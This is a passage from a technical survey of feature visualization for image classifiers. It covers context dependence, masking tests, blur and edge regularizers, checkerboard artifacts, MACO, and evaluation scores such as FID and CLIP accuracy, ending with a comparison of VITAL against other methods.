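Networks use context, and not only in odd cases like the dumbbells. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) studied a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five neurons in the next-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score. Five crowd workers per neuron looked at the photographs that activated it most, with the important areas highlighted, and decided whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. For 160 of the 1,160 neuron-class pairs (about 14 per cent), the majority chose a separate object or the background. One neuron for the class "band aid", for example, was judged to respond to fingers. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one such neuron. These shares may not hold for ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi chose the classes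 on which several networks were most and least accurate.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) finds similar features, including hands for "king snake" and trees or bushes for "groom". It also shows photographs that four ImageNet classifiers assign to the class even though the photographs contain only the context.

Hidden units can depend on context too. *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, a catalogue of GoogLeNet's channels, describes a unit in layer mixed4b that responds to trees in front of sky and ground, and neurons in mixed4c that respond to dogs only when they are on a leash. An image of a dog alone on a plain background would misrepresent those neurons. A visualization should therefore include the context whenever it is part of what the unit detects.

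*Targeted Background Removal* trains a classifier on photographs without backgrounds. The resulting visualizations may be plainer, but this doesn't solve the problem because they show what the new classifier has learned. A researcher who wants to know why the original classifier needs an arm to recognize a dumbbell has to visualize the original classifier.

### Replacing the background

The most direct test is to remove the background and measure the activation again:

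1. Measure the activation for the full visualization.
2. Fill everything outside the object with grey and measure again.
3. Restore the background, fill the object with grey instead, and measure again.
4. Measure the activation for a plain grey image, as a baseline.

The numbers below are invented, for two units whose visualizations both show an object in a landscape.

| Image | First unit | Second unit |
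|---|---|---|
| Full image | 20 | 20 |
| Object on grey | 18 | 9 |
| Background alone | 2 | 10 |
| Plain grey | 0 | 0 |

For the first unit, the object alone keeps 90 per cent of the activation. The landscape probably came from the regularizer, and a plainer picture would be better. For the second unit, the object alone gives less than half of the activation, and the background alone gives slightly more than the object. Removing the landscape from its picture would hide half of what the unit responds to.

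It also helps to check whether the two parts simply add up:

I = a(full) − a(object) − a + a(grey)

I is 0 for the first unit and 1 for the second. Both values are small, so the object and background contribute almost independently. The second unit may be polysemantic if the object and the landscape are unrelated. A unit that responds only to dogs on leashes would have a large I, because a dog or a leash alone would activate it only weakly, but both together would activate it strongly.

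If the unit is a channel, a background can contribute a lot to its activation just because it is large. The researcher should look at the grid of activations to see whether any position in the background is strongly active.

The same test works on photographs, where it shows whether the unit relies on context in ordinary use. Singla and Feizi ran a similar test but measured classification accuracy rather than a unit's activation. They added noise either to the areas that the object neurons respond to or to the areas that the context neurons respond to. For the class "drake", noise in the context areas reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 per cent, against less than 5 per cent for noise in the object areas. Across all the classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in the context areas as from noise in the object areas. A researcher can also keep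 the object and vary the background. Olah and colleagues drew synthetic curves on various backgrounds, and the curve detectors responded as expected, which is good evidence that the background doesn't affect their response.

### How masking can mislead

A grey fill removes the background, but it also creates an image unlike anything in the training set. Fur next to flat grey has fine detail on one side and none on the other. High-low frequency detectors respond to this pattern, so masking could raise their activation. Cutting out the object leaves its outline behind, which might account for part of the second unit's 10 for "background alone". When the activation falls, the cause may be the unusual image rather than the lost context.

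Other fills also have problems. In an experiment with people, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) covered a square of each photograph with the average colour of the pixels underneath. This softens the change in colour but still adds four straight edges. Noise avoids a hard outline, but networks are sensitive to fine patterns. A background from another photograph looks natural but may contain something else that the unit responds to.

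No fill is neutral, so trying several is safer. If the object scores about 9 on grey, on a blur and on a few different photographs, the 9 is probably right. Masking an equally large area that shouldn't matter shows roughly how much the masking itself changes the activation.

Dreyer and colleagues crop the photographs in *PURE* to the relevant region, which avoids the fill. But the researcher usually has to enlarge the crop to the network's input size, and a unit that detects curves with a radius of about 60 pixels may not respond to the same curve at twice the size. A rectangular crop also keeps some of the background.

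Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier method that finds which region of a photograph activates a unit by moving a patch across the photograph and recording where the activation drops. This method doesn't need an outline of the object. In a network trained to recognize scenes, both this method and their own image generator indicated that unit 106 responds to television screens, but the generator's images also showed people on the screens. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the unit also responds to people on television. That may be true, but the people could also have appeared in the generated images because screens in photographs often show them. Measuring the unit's activation for blank screens would help to decide between these explanations.

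### Amplifying a photograph

A researcher can also start with a photograph and see what the algorithm strengthens, instead of removing things from an image. Singla and Feizi did this for a neuron whose activation was high on a photograph of a cougar near some wires. A heatmap of the important areas covered both the cougar and the wires. When they changed the photograph to raise the neuron's activation, the wires became more prominent, which suggested that the neuron responds to wires.

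Their network's resistance to adversarial examples made this easier. In an ordinary network, the same procedure tends to produce either changes too slight to see or strange shapes all over the image. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) gets clear results from ordinary networks by maximizing

a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

Here x₀ is the photograph, x is the changed image, τ is a random crop with added noise, and h is the activations of an early layer. The second term is a penalty that keeps the early-layer activations for the changed image close to those for the photograph. At each step, the algorithm averages over 16 random versions of τ. If the penalty compares pixels, faint patterns spread over the whole image. If it compares a late layer, objects appear that were not in the photograph. With an early layer, the changes concentrate on the details that drive the unit, and the background hardly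 changes.

Amplifying an output in a photograph can explain individual mistakes. A network had labelled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and amplifying the "truck" output showed that it had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. *Feature Accentuation* also reports a small test in which people predicted which of two images would activate a unit strongly. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time with amplified photographs, 55.9 per cent with strongly activating dataset examples and 50.3 per cent with no help. The paper calls the advantage of amplification statistically significant, but the gap over dataset examples is only half the size of the reported standard errors, so this is weak evidence.

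*Feature Accentuation* points out two weaknesses in its method that matter for judging context. First, the algorithm can add a feature that was never there. When it amplified the "school bus" output for a photograph of an iguana, the image changed a great deal, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. Second, a photograph that already shows the feature fully doesn't change, so unchanged grass could mean either that the unit doesn't respond to grass or that the grass already activates it as much as grass can. The proposed remedy is to show the changes only where a separate heatmap marks the original photograph as important for the unit. The heatmap's scale is based on many photographs, so that the heatmap for a photograph without the feature is almost blank. The result depends on how accurate the heatmap is.

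The penalty can also hide the context a researcher is looking for. If the starting photograph shows a dumbbell on a bare floor, a weak penalty might let an arm appear, while a strong one would prevent it. The starting photograph also influences the result. When Mordvintsev and colleagues amplified whole layers in this way, horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. It is therefore best to start from several photographs, some with the suspected context and some without it, and to try more than one value of λ. If arms appear on dumbbells in a gym, on a floor and on a shop shelf, they are unlikely to be caused by any one photograph.

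## Should the image have clear boundaries and fine detail?

A boundary is clear if brightness or colour changes within a few pixels, so that a viewer can see where a beak stops and the sky begins. Fine detail means patterns only a few pixels wide, such as hairs or the weave of a cloth. Clear boundaries help people recognize a shape, and fine detail helps them tell fur from moss. A picture can have one without the other, such as a cartoon with hardly any fine detail or a close-up of fur with no clear boundaries.

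Removing noise conflicts with preserving clear boundaries and fine detail. Sharp edges, hairs and many artifacts all depend on an image's high spatial frequencies, so a regularizer that weakens those frequencies weakens all three. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) argue that the search should be restricted to natural-looking images because a classifier's behaviour is essentially unspecified for anything else. That is a reason to remove artifacts, but it doesn't help distinguish them from fine detail.

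### A step and a ramp

Brightness along a row of pixels can rise from 0 to 1 in one step, which makes a sharp edge, or in ten steps of 0.1, which makes a blurred one. Total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, is 1 in both cases. The sum of squared differences is 1 for the sharp edge and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for the blurred one, so only a penalty on squared differences favours the blurred edge.

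Adding two rows of grain, in which brightness goes up and down alternately, shows what the penalties do to texture.

| Row of pixels | Absolute differences | Squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge: one step of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred edge: ten steps of 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Faint grain: ten steps of 0.1, up and down | 1 | 0.1 |
| Strong grain: ten steps of 1, up and down | 10 | 10 |

Either penalty is ten times as large for strong grain as for a single sharp edge, even if the grain depicts fur. Total variation therefore penalizes isolated boundaries only lightly but discourages fine detail, and it pushes images towards flat patches with sharp borders. Each penalty is exactly the same for the faint grain as for the blurred edge, because it does not depend on whether a difference goes up or down, so neither penalty can discourage faint noise without equally discouraging gentle shading.

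Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, put both penalties into one formula:

R(x) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2)

Here x(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j. Total variation has β = 1 and the squared penalty has β = 2. A rise of 1 spread over n equal steps incurs a penalty of n · (1/n)^β = n^(1−β), so a larger β penalises blur less, and a β below 1 would favour sharp edges. Values below 1 also better match the differences between neighbouring pixels in photographs.

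Mahendran and Vedaldi nevertheless chose values of β above 1, because β = 1 left isolated spikes in the images they reconstructed from a network's activations. In two dimensions, the penalty for a bright patch with a sharp border is roughly proportional to the border's length, so the smallest patch incurs the smallest penalty. Pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network, keep only some positions, and the spikes appeared there. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but made the image look washed out. Sharpness alone is therefore not a sign of quality, since a penalty that permits sharp edges also permits artifacts like these spikes.

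### Blurring and its repairs

Blurring the image at every step is a cruder method, which Nguyen and colleagues replaced with reducing its total variation in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. After each step towards a higher activation, their algorithm searches for an image close to the current one but with less total variation.

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues writes the version with blur as

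xₜ₊₁ = r(xₜ) + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂x

where r is the blur. Its effect accumulates because it acts on the whole image again at every step. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the strength of a wave by

h = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

where f is the number of cycles per pixel. If the gradient added the same amount g to a wave at every step, the wave would eventually settle at a strength of εg/(1 − h). For a blur one pixel wide, a wave 100 pixels long would settle at about 500 times what a single step adds, a wave of ten pixels at about 5.6 times, and a wave of two pixels at barely more than one step's worth. This is the sense in which *Feature Visualization* describes blurring as a penalty on the squared strength of each wave, weighted by frequency. A sharp edge needs waves of all lengths in the right proportions, so it comes out rounded.

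A bilateral filter largely preserves strong edges because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness. *Feature Visualization* says this helps slightly. The filter still smooths away faint edges, and it can leave a strong speckle because the speckle has no similar neighbours to average with.

Other researchers blur the gradient instead of the image. Short waves then grow more slowly, but they can still form if the gradient keeps adding them. This preserves fine detail better, since hairs that raise the activation at every step will survive, but artifacts that do the same will survive too.

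Mahendran and Vedaldi also compared visualizations of AlexNet's "tree frog" output unit with and without random shifts, and found larger and crisper structures with the shifts. The regularizer that harms edges least may be one that doesn't penalize high spatial frequencies at all.

### Where the checkerboards come from

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explain the checkerboard pattern in the gradient by counting how many filter windows contain each pixel. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. In backpropagation, the gradient for a pixel is the sum of the contributions from all the windows that contain it, so pixels 3 and 5 receive two contributions each, and pixels 4 and 6 receive one.

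In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels receive four contributions and others one. If all contributions were equal, gradient ascent would change the former four times as fast, creating a regular grid. Several such layers can produce grids at several scales.

When the filter's width is a multiple of its stride, the overlap is even. This doesn't remove the problem, because networks learn the filter weights, and these can still be uneven. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window, adds a less regular pattern because the whole gradient goes to the position of that value. Odena and colleagues believe this explains the irregular noise in their images. The artifacts were severe when they ran the algorithm with the network always at the same position, and moving it at every step reduced them.

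A checkerboard in the visualization reflects a real property of the unit, whose activation is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours. Odena and colleagues suggest that this might make adversarial examples worse, though they didn't investigate it. The argument for leaving the checkerboard out is that detail in photographs doesn't line up with the network's grid, so a hair, for example, is as likely to fall on an even pixel as on an odd one.

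### MACO: fixing how much detail there is

With each of the penalties above, someone has to choose how strongly to discourage short waves. MACO instead uses photographs to set how strong the short waves should be. Fel, Boissin and colleagues introduced it in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* after comparing visualizations with photographs. They used Fourier optimization to make ten images for each of the 1,000 output units of a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. On average, short waves were much stronger in these images than in ImageNet photographs. Visualizations of the older networks LeNet and VGG did not show this excess.

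The Fourier transform F describes each wave in an image by two numbers. The magnitude r is the strength of the wave, and the phase φ gives the position of its crests. MACO sets the magnitudes once and searches only over the phases:

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))], with r = the average of |F(x)| over photographs x

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, τ is a random transformation, and E is the average over such transformations. The procedure is as follows:

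1. Measure the strength of every wave in a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and average over the photographs.
2. Combine these strengths with a set of starting phases to make an image.
3. Add a little random noise, cut out a random part of the image (about a quarter of it on average) and enlarge the part to the network's input size.
4. Find how the unit's activation would change with each phase, and adjust the phases accordingly.
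5. Repeat from step 2, with the new phases, for 256 steps.

Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values the algorithm has to adjust. The algorithm also needs no λ, because it doesn't balance naturalness against activation.

A square wave shows why phase matters for boundaries. The sum sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + ... gives a wave that jumps between two levels. The jump is sharp because all the component waves cross zero there together. If each component shifts by a random amount, the magnitudes stay the same, but the jump breaks up into irregular ripples. The magnitudes thus determine how much fine structure an image has, but whether that structure forms edges or noise depends on the phases. Fixing the magnitudes prevents excess noise, but the search must still find phases that turn the short waves into edges.

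Fel and colleagues justify the choice with evidence about human vision. People are more sensitive to differences in phase than in magnitude, they write, and recognize objects by phase. The usual demonstration combines the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, and the result looks like the photograph that supplied the phases. The five works they cite for the claim don't seem to agree entirely. In the title of one, Guyader and others (2004) call rapid scene categorization "an amplitude-based process", and amplitude is another word for magnitude. Perhaps phase matters more for recognizing an object and magnitude for getting the gist of a scene. This evidence is about what people see, so it supports MACO as a way to make readable images but doesn't show whether a network depends on phase in the same way.

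MACO also produces a mask. The algorithm computes the gradient for every pixel to adjust the phases, and Fel and colleagues average these gradients over all the steps. Areas with large average gradients, where the activation was most sensitive during the search, become opaque in the finished picture, and the rest becomes transparent. The mask can hide areas that never mattered, which also helps with the criterion of a simple context. But an opaque area that fades out around a bird's head looks like a head with an outline, even if the image underneath has no edge there. Anyone who judges boundaries should therefore look at the image without the mask.

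The random crops and the added noise also help keep the images close to photographs. With the full method, the average activation of output units in FlexiViT, another vision transformer, was 5.12. Removing the mask and the crops raised it to 8.18, and also removing the noise raised it to 11.7, while the images moved further from photographs. Fixed magnitudes alone evidently still allow images that activate the unit strongly but look unnatural.

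### The network makes a difference too

The same method gives clearer pictures for some networks than for others. Fel and colleagues observe that MACO's images become more abstract as networks become more complex. Görgün and colleagues compared methods on five networks and found highly repetitive patterns in MACO's images for ResNet-50 and for a large vision transformer. Natural magnitudes therefore don't guarantee a clear picture.

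The most striking case involves the training of the network. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained two kinds of ResNet-50. The standard kind learns weights θ that make the average error L(x, y) small for photographs x with labels y. The adversarially trained kind minimizes

the average of max L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

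so it has to classify each photograph correctly even after the most harmful small change. In practice, an algorithm looks for that change during training, and the network then learns from the altered photograph.

They then maximized individual activations in the next-to-last layer without a regularizer. The standard network's images looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image, while the adversarially trained network's images showed recognizable features such as stripes and red limbs. Maximizing the same activation produced the same feature from different starting images, including noise, and the feature was also visible in the test photographs that produced the highest activation. Images from VGG16, a standard network that visualizes comparatively well, were much harder to recognize than those from the adversarially trained network, even with random shifts and rotations.

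The evidence is again a set of pictures for readers to judge. Most come from a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, though Engstrom and colleagues report nearly identical results for the full set. Since the objective doesn't reward smooth or natural images, the clear edges and textures must come from the network or, in part, from the starting image. This avoids the usual difficulty of separating a regularizer's effects from the unit's.

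But adversarial training changes what the network learns, so the clearer picture is of a different network from the standard one, as with the classifiers trained on photographs without backgrounds. Engstrom and colleagues describe the training as a prior on the features a network can learn. It builds the preference for human-like features into the network instead of the visualization, and usually makes the network slightly less accurate.

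Their other experiment gives a stronger reason not to remove fine patterns. They changed one photograph until its activations in the next-to-last layer nearly matched those of a quite different photograph. The changed photograph still looked much like the original when they used the standard network, but it took on the visible content of the other photograph when they used the adversarially trained one. Patterns that people hardly notice can therefore almost completely determine the standard network's late activations. Engstrom and colleagues also cite work suggesting that some of these patterns help classify real photographs, which strengthens the objection that removing them hides part of what a unit responds to.

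### What detail and outlines can wrongly suggest

If a visualization shows a bird with crisp feathers, the feathers may be there because they activate the unit or because a generator added them. Generators also introduce artifacts, since many enlarge images with an operation that has the same uneven overlap as the gradient. Odena and colleagues found that such generators produce checkerboard patterns before any training.

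MACO's fixed magnitudes are a third possible source of detail. Every MACO image has the same total strength at each wavelength, whether the unit responds to feathers or to fog. The optimization can change where the short waves appear but can't remove them. The amount of detail in a MACO image is therefore no evidence about the unit, although its arrangement may be. The constraint can also exclude the right image. For example, MACO can't produce regular stripes over the whole image, because they concentrate their strength in a few waves and the average photograph doesn't. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualization, such as one of a spurious feature, may have to depart from the magnitudes of natural images.

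Görgün and colleagues take detail from the reference photographs. Their method sorts the activations in each channel by size and matches them to those of the photographs. For ResNet-50, matching only the first and last blocks of layers was enough to produce good images, and the first block accounted for low-level features such as texture. They still add a total variation penalty to remove small artifacts. The results sometimes look like paintings by Manet, yet people in their study found them easier to understand than images from earlier methods. The methods differ in much more than fine detail, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it does show that an image can be easy to understand without photographic sharpness.

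Blur is correct for some units. An image of a high-low frequency detector needs one smooth side, so making it sharp everywhere would misrepresent the unit. An image of a unit that responds to clouds or haze may correctly have no edges. An image of the dog-fur channel, unit 143, needs fine detail but no outline.

A crisp outline also makes the unit look precisely tuned, but the picture can't show whether it is, because activation maximization finds a peak without measuring its width. One unit might output 10 for a curve with a radius of 60 pixels and still output 9 at 40 or 90 pixels, while another drops from 10 to 1 once the radius is off by five pixels. The algorithm could draw the same sharp curve for both.

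### How to check for it

Looking closely at an image shows whether it has edges and detail. To test whether they matter to the unit, a researcher can remove one range of spatial frequencies from the image and measure the activation again, then do the same with photographs that activate the unit strongly. The numbers in this example are invented, and a plain grey image is assumed to give an activation of 0.

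| Waves removed | Activation for the visualization | Average activation for photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 |
| Shorter than 4 pixels | 6 | 9.5 |
| 4 to 16 pixels | 17 | 4 |
| Longer than 16 pixels | 18 | 8 |

Removing the shortest waves lowers the unit's activation by 70 per cent for the visualization and 5 per cent for the photographs. The unit therefore responds to the visualization mostly because of fine structure that hardly matters in photographs, and a viewer should distrust that structure even if it looks like fur. The photographs depend mostly on waves of 4 to 16 pixels, so a better visualization would have its detail in that range. If the photographs had also lost most of their activation, the fine structure would have been worth keeping, even if it looked like noise.

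The filter should weaken waves gradually around the limits of the range, because an abrupt cut-off leaves ripples beside every edge. A useful variant shuffles the phases of the waves in the range but keeps their strengths. If removing the waves lowers the activation but shuffling their phases doesn't, the unit probably responds to the amount of texture at that scale. If shuffling also lowers the activation, the arrangement matters, as it would for an edge or a row of feathers.

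A filter on the whole image changes edges and texture together, so boundaries need a separate test. The researcher can blur only a narrow strip along the outline, by one pixel, then two, four and eight. If the activation barely changes, the unit doesn't need the sharp outline, which may have come from the regularizer. Blurring only the inside of the object tests the texture in the same way. To measure how precisely the unit is tuned, the researcher has to change the shape itself, for example by drawing the curve at several radii and recording the activation for each.

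Shifting the image slightly can reveal a checkerboard artifact. If the first layer has a stride of two pixels, a pattern that depends on that stride should lose activation when the image shifts by one pixel and regain most of it when the image shifts by two. Grids from deeper layers repeat over longer distances, so shifts of up to 16 or 32 pixels are worth trying. An edge or a patch of fur should produce about the same activation at every shift, at least when the unit is a channel.

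A researcher can run the method on an untrained network with the same architecture to see what the method adds by itself. Any grid or grain that appears there can't reflect what the trained unit has learned. For MACO, an image with the standard magnitudes and random phases is another baseline, since it has as much detail as a MACO visualization but wasn't optimized for any unit.

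## How do researchers score one method against another?

The checks in the previous sections examine one picture of one unit. To compare methods, researchers compute a score over several hundred pictures or more. Most of these scores work only for output units, because each output unit has a class name and a set of labelled photographs.

### Activation and classification

The simplest score is how strongly the finished image activates the unit. A high score shows that the search succeeded, but it is unrelated to the four pictorial criteria. For example, the noise that CaffeNet classified as a bell pepper would score well.

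An activation of 12 also means little unless the reader knows the unit's usual range. Görgün and colleagues therefore compared visualizations of 90 hidden neurons in ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activate each neuron most. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a random visualization activates the neuron more than a random one of those photographs. Their own method, VITAL, scored 0.56, Fourier optimization 0.31 and MACO 0.26. The last two methods maximize activation, but their scores below 0.5 mean that their visualizations usually activated the neuron less than the photographs did. One possible reason is that both methods optimized enlarged crops, and the whole image may activate the neuron less than the crops did.

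A related score is the share of visualizations that the network assigns to the intended class. For the output units of ResNet-50, this was 99.9 per cent for VITAL, 100 per cent for DeepInversion (an earlier method that also uses activation statistics), 29.4 per cent for MACO and 21.3 per cent for Fourier optimization. An image that raises one class's activation can raise another's even more. For MACO's picture of a Maltese dog, for example, the network gave "silky terrier" 41 per cent and "coral reef" 20 per cent. Low accuracy can therefore reveal content that belongs to other classes, which relates loosely to the criterion of a simple context. However, the bell pepper noise would still count as a success, because the network assigns it to the intended class.

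### Distance from photographs

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, to judge networks that generate images. It compares a set of synthetic images with a set of photographs:

1. Run both sets through a trained network, usually Inception-V3, and record the activations of a late layer for every image.
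2. For each set, compute the average activations μ and the covariance table Σ, which records how much the activations vary and which ones vary together.
3. Compute the distance between the two summaries:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. A low FID means the two sets have similar averages and variation. If the layer had only one activation, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula would reduce to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

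Suppose the photographs' activations cluster around 5 with a standard deviation of 2. If every synthetic image gives exactly 5, the FID is 4, because the images lack variety. If half of them give 3 and half give 7, the mean and standard deviation match those of the photographs and the FID is 0, although no synthetic image gives a value near 5. FID fully describes the difference only if both sets of activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) cites recent work arguing that network activations generally don't.

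The result also depends on the network that supplies the activations. When Görgün and colleagues computed FID for visualizations of ConvNeXt, another classifier, MACO did better than Fourier optimization with ResNet-50's activations (370 against 454) but slightly worse with ConvNeXt's own (62.6 against 59.6). The ranking also reversed for one of the vision transformers. The main results use each network's own activations, although the researchers write that they use ResNet-50's. In these results, MACO's FID is 1.8 for the classifier DenseNet121 and 947 for a vision transformer, a gap that reflects the scale of the activations. With ResNet-50's activations for both, the values are 419 and 372.

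How well these scores agree with human judgment is also uncertain. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) cites a large study that found no strong relationship between FID and people's ability to tell generated images from real ones. According to *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, such scores agree best with people when computed from the activations of the network DINOv2, and hardly at all when computed from those of SimCLRv2. This work concerns images meant to pass as photographs, not whether a person can tell what a unit detects.

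FID describes a set of images, so it can't identify a bad picture within the set. The plausibility score, which Fel and colleagues introduced with MACO, applies to single pictures. It uses the activations of the network's intermediate layers to measure how far a visualization is from the nearest photographs of its class, and lower values are better. A copy of a training photograph would get a perfect score but show nothing about the unit. Engstrom and colleagues found that images with nearly the same late activations can look quite different, so an unreadable image might also score well.

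Both scores reflect all four pictorial criteria, but only to the extent that photographs of the class meet them. If most photographs of lawn mowers show a lawn, a picture with a lawn will probably score better than one without, whatever the unit responds to.

Fel and colleagues computed both scores for 500 output units in each of three networks. MACO's plausibility scores were between 1,097 and 1,473, compared with 1,815 to 1,837 for Fourier optimization. The FID scores were closer, and for one network MACO scored 313 and Fourier optimization 318. The researchers left out methods with a learned prior because these would inevitably score better on both measures. Leaving them out kept the comparison fair to MACO, but the reason for doing so implies that a method can improve both scores by using a better model of photographs, without representing the unit any better.

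The full results of their experiment on FlexiViT, in which they removed parts of each method, show how these scores conflict with activation.

| Version | Activation | FID | Plausibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MACO | 5.12 | 211 | 572 |
| Without mask | 5.05 | 208 | 618 |
| Without mask or crops | 8.18 | 299 | 680 |
| Without mask, crops or noise | 11.7 | 325 | 707 |
| Fourier optimization | 3.22 | 259 | 673 |
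| Fourier without transformations | 12.4 | 313 | 736 |

Of these versions, Fourier optimization without transformations ranks first by activation and last by plausibility. The scores are comparable only within the table, because complete MACO has a different plausibility score, 1,473, for the same network in the main comparison.

### Recognition by other networks

A transfer score is the accuracy of other classifiers on the visualizations. Fel and colleagues used six classifiers, including VGG16 and DenseNet. For visualizations made from a ResNet, these classifiers recognized 82 to 97 per cent of MACO's images and 20 to 64 per cent of those from Fourier optimization. For FlexiViT, the ranges were 64 to 96 per cent for MACO and 25 to 61 per cent for Fourier optimization.

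A high value means the picture contains something that several networks associate with the class. This might be a whole object, a repeated fragment or an arm holding a dumbbell, because classifiers trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcuts. If only one network had learned to look for the arm, an accurate picture of its dumbbell unit might transfer badly, and so get a low score for revealing a fault in the network. Fel and colleagues accept that pictures of spurious features may score worse. They also say that no single score is enough, and suggest that the three together give a more complete assessment. But all three favour pictures that resemble the class, so combining them doesn't remove that bias.

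MACO's high transfer scores are hard to reconcile with the results of Görgün and colleagues. When they had ResNet-50 classify MACO's pictures of the network's own output units, the score was 29.4 per cent, and it fell to 2.1 per cent when they made the pictures larger. The two groups used different versions of the network and different image sizes, and scores evidently depend on these choices as well as on the method.

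CLIP, which learned from captions, provides a judge with different training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put each class name into 80 phrases such as "a photo of a tiger".
2. Convert each phrase into a list of numbers with CLIP's text network, and average the 80 lists for each class.
3. Convert the visualization into a list of the same length with CLIP's image network.
4. Choose the class whose list has the highest cosine similarity to that of the visualization.

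The score is the share of pictures for which CLIP chooses the right class. It comes closest to measuring whether a picture is readable, but it doesn't require a single whole object. CLIP might choose "tiger" for a picture of two tigers or a patch of striped fur. CLIP also responds to written words, as its Spider-Man neuron does, so lettering in a picture might lead it to the right class.

CLIP-based scores can conflict with people's impressions. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's larger pictures easier to read than its smaller ones, but CLIP's accuracy fell from 12.9 per cent on the smaller pictures to 1.6 per cent on the larger ones. They treat their own impression as subjective and the score as better evidence. But visualizations are meant to inform people, so the conflict could equally count against the score.

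### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

VITAL aims to avoid repeated patterns, which produce high activations at many positions in a channel. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose 50 reference images. For an output unit, these are random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the patches of photographs that activate it most.
2. In each channel of several layers, sort every reference image's activations from lowest to highest, and average them rank by rank.
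3. Rank the synthetic image's activations in the same channel, and give each position the reference value of the same rank as its target.
4. Change the image to reduce the average squared difference between its activations and the targets.

Suppose a channel has four positions, where the synthetic image gives 2, 7, 1 and 4, and the reference values are 0, 1, 3 and 8. The targets are then 1, 8, 0 and 3, and the average squared difference is 1. An image that repeats the pattern everywhere might give 6, 7, 8 and 9, which raises the average to 24.5. The method therefore discourages repetition unless the reference photographs also contain it.

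Sorting discards the activations' positions, so the method can't directly check that an object's parts are in the right places. Görgün and colleagues report that a picture of a Persian cat lost local detail and had unrealistic structure, and people found the pictures of an ambulance and a vacuum cleaner hard to interpret.

Matching activations can also copy irrelevant surroundings. If a hidden unit detects beaks and most of its reference images contain grass, the grass channels will be active in those images. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation A by a relevance R before matching:

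A′ = A ⊙ R

The symbol ⊙ means position-by-position multiplication. R comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the chosen unit to estimate how much each earlier activation contributed to that unit's response. Grass with a relevance near zero has almost no influence on the picture.

In the main comparison, Görgün and colleagues use relevance only for hidden units. When they tried it for the output unit "agaric", a mushroom, the picture showed little except the cap and the colour of the spore print. They describe this as a trade-off between what people can understand and what the network uses. By their account, the pictures of output units scored below are therefore easier to understand but somewhat less faithful to the network.

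They visualized all 1,000 ImageNet classes with three random seeds each. The table gives the percentage that CLIP recognized, with real photographs for comparison.

| Network | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 29.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8 | 7.2 | – | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | – | 68.2 | 64.8 |
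| ViT-L-32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | – | 56.0 | 65.8 |

VITAL leads by a large margin on all five networks. It also scores higher than MACO and Fourier optimization when each network classifies its own visualizations, with an accuracy of 89.6 per cent for ViT-L-32 and at least 99.8 per cent for the others. One score isn't enough, because on ResNet-50 DeepInversion had a better FID than VITAL (35.8 against 58.8) and perfect accuracy, but CLIP recognized less than half as many of its pictures as of VITAL's.

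CLIP recognized more of VITAL's pictures for ViT-L-16 than of real photographs, possibly because the pictures show what is typical of a class, while a photograph may show an object half hidden or from an odd angle. But VITAL starts with 50 photographs of the class, so some of what CLIP recognizes could come from those photographs instead of the unit.

An experiment by Görgün and colleagues with ResNet-50 supports this concern. When they added 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent and FID worsened from 58.8 to 113.3. The unit was the same throughout, so the reference photographs must account for the change. ResNet-50 still classified 99.9 per cent of the pictures correctly, so its accuracy did not show that the pictures had become worse. The size of the reference set also matters. Five photographs gave a better FID (40.3) but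 a lower CLIP accuracy (57.6 per cent) than 50 did.

### The two user studies of VITAL

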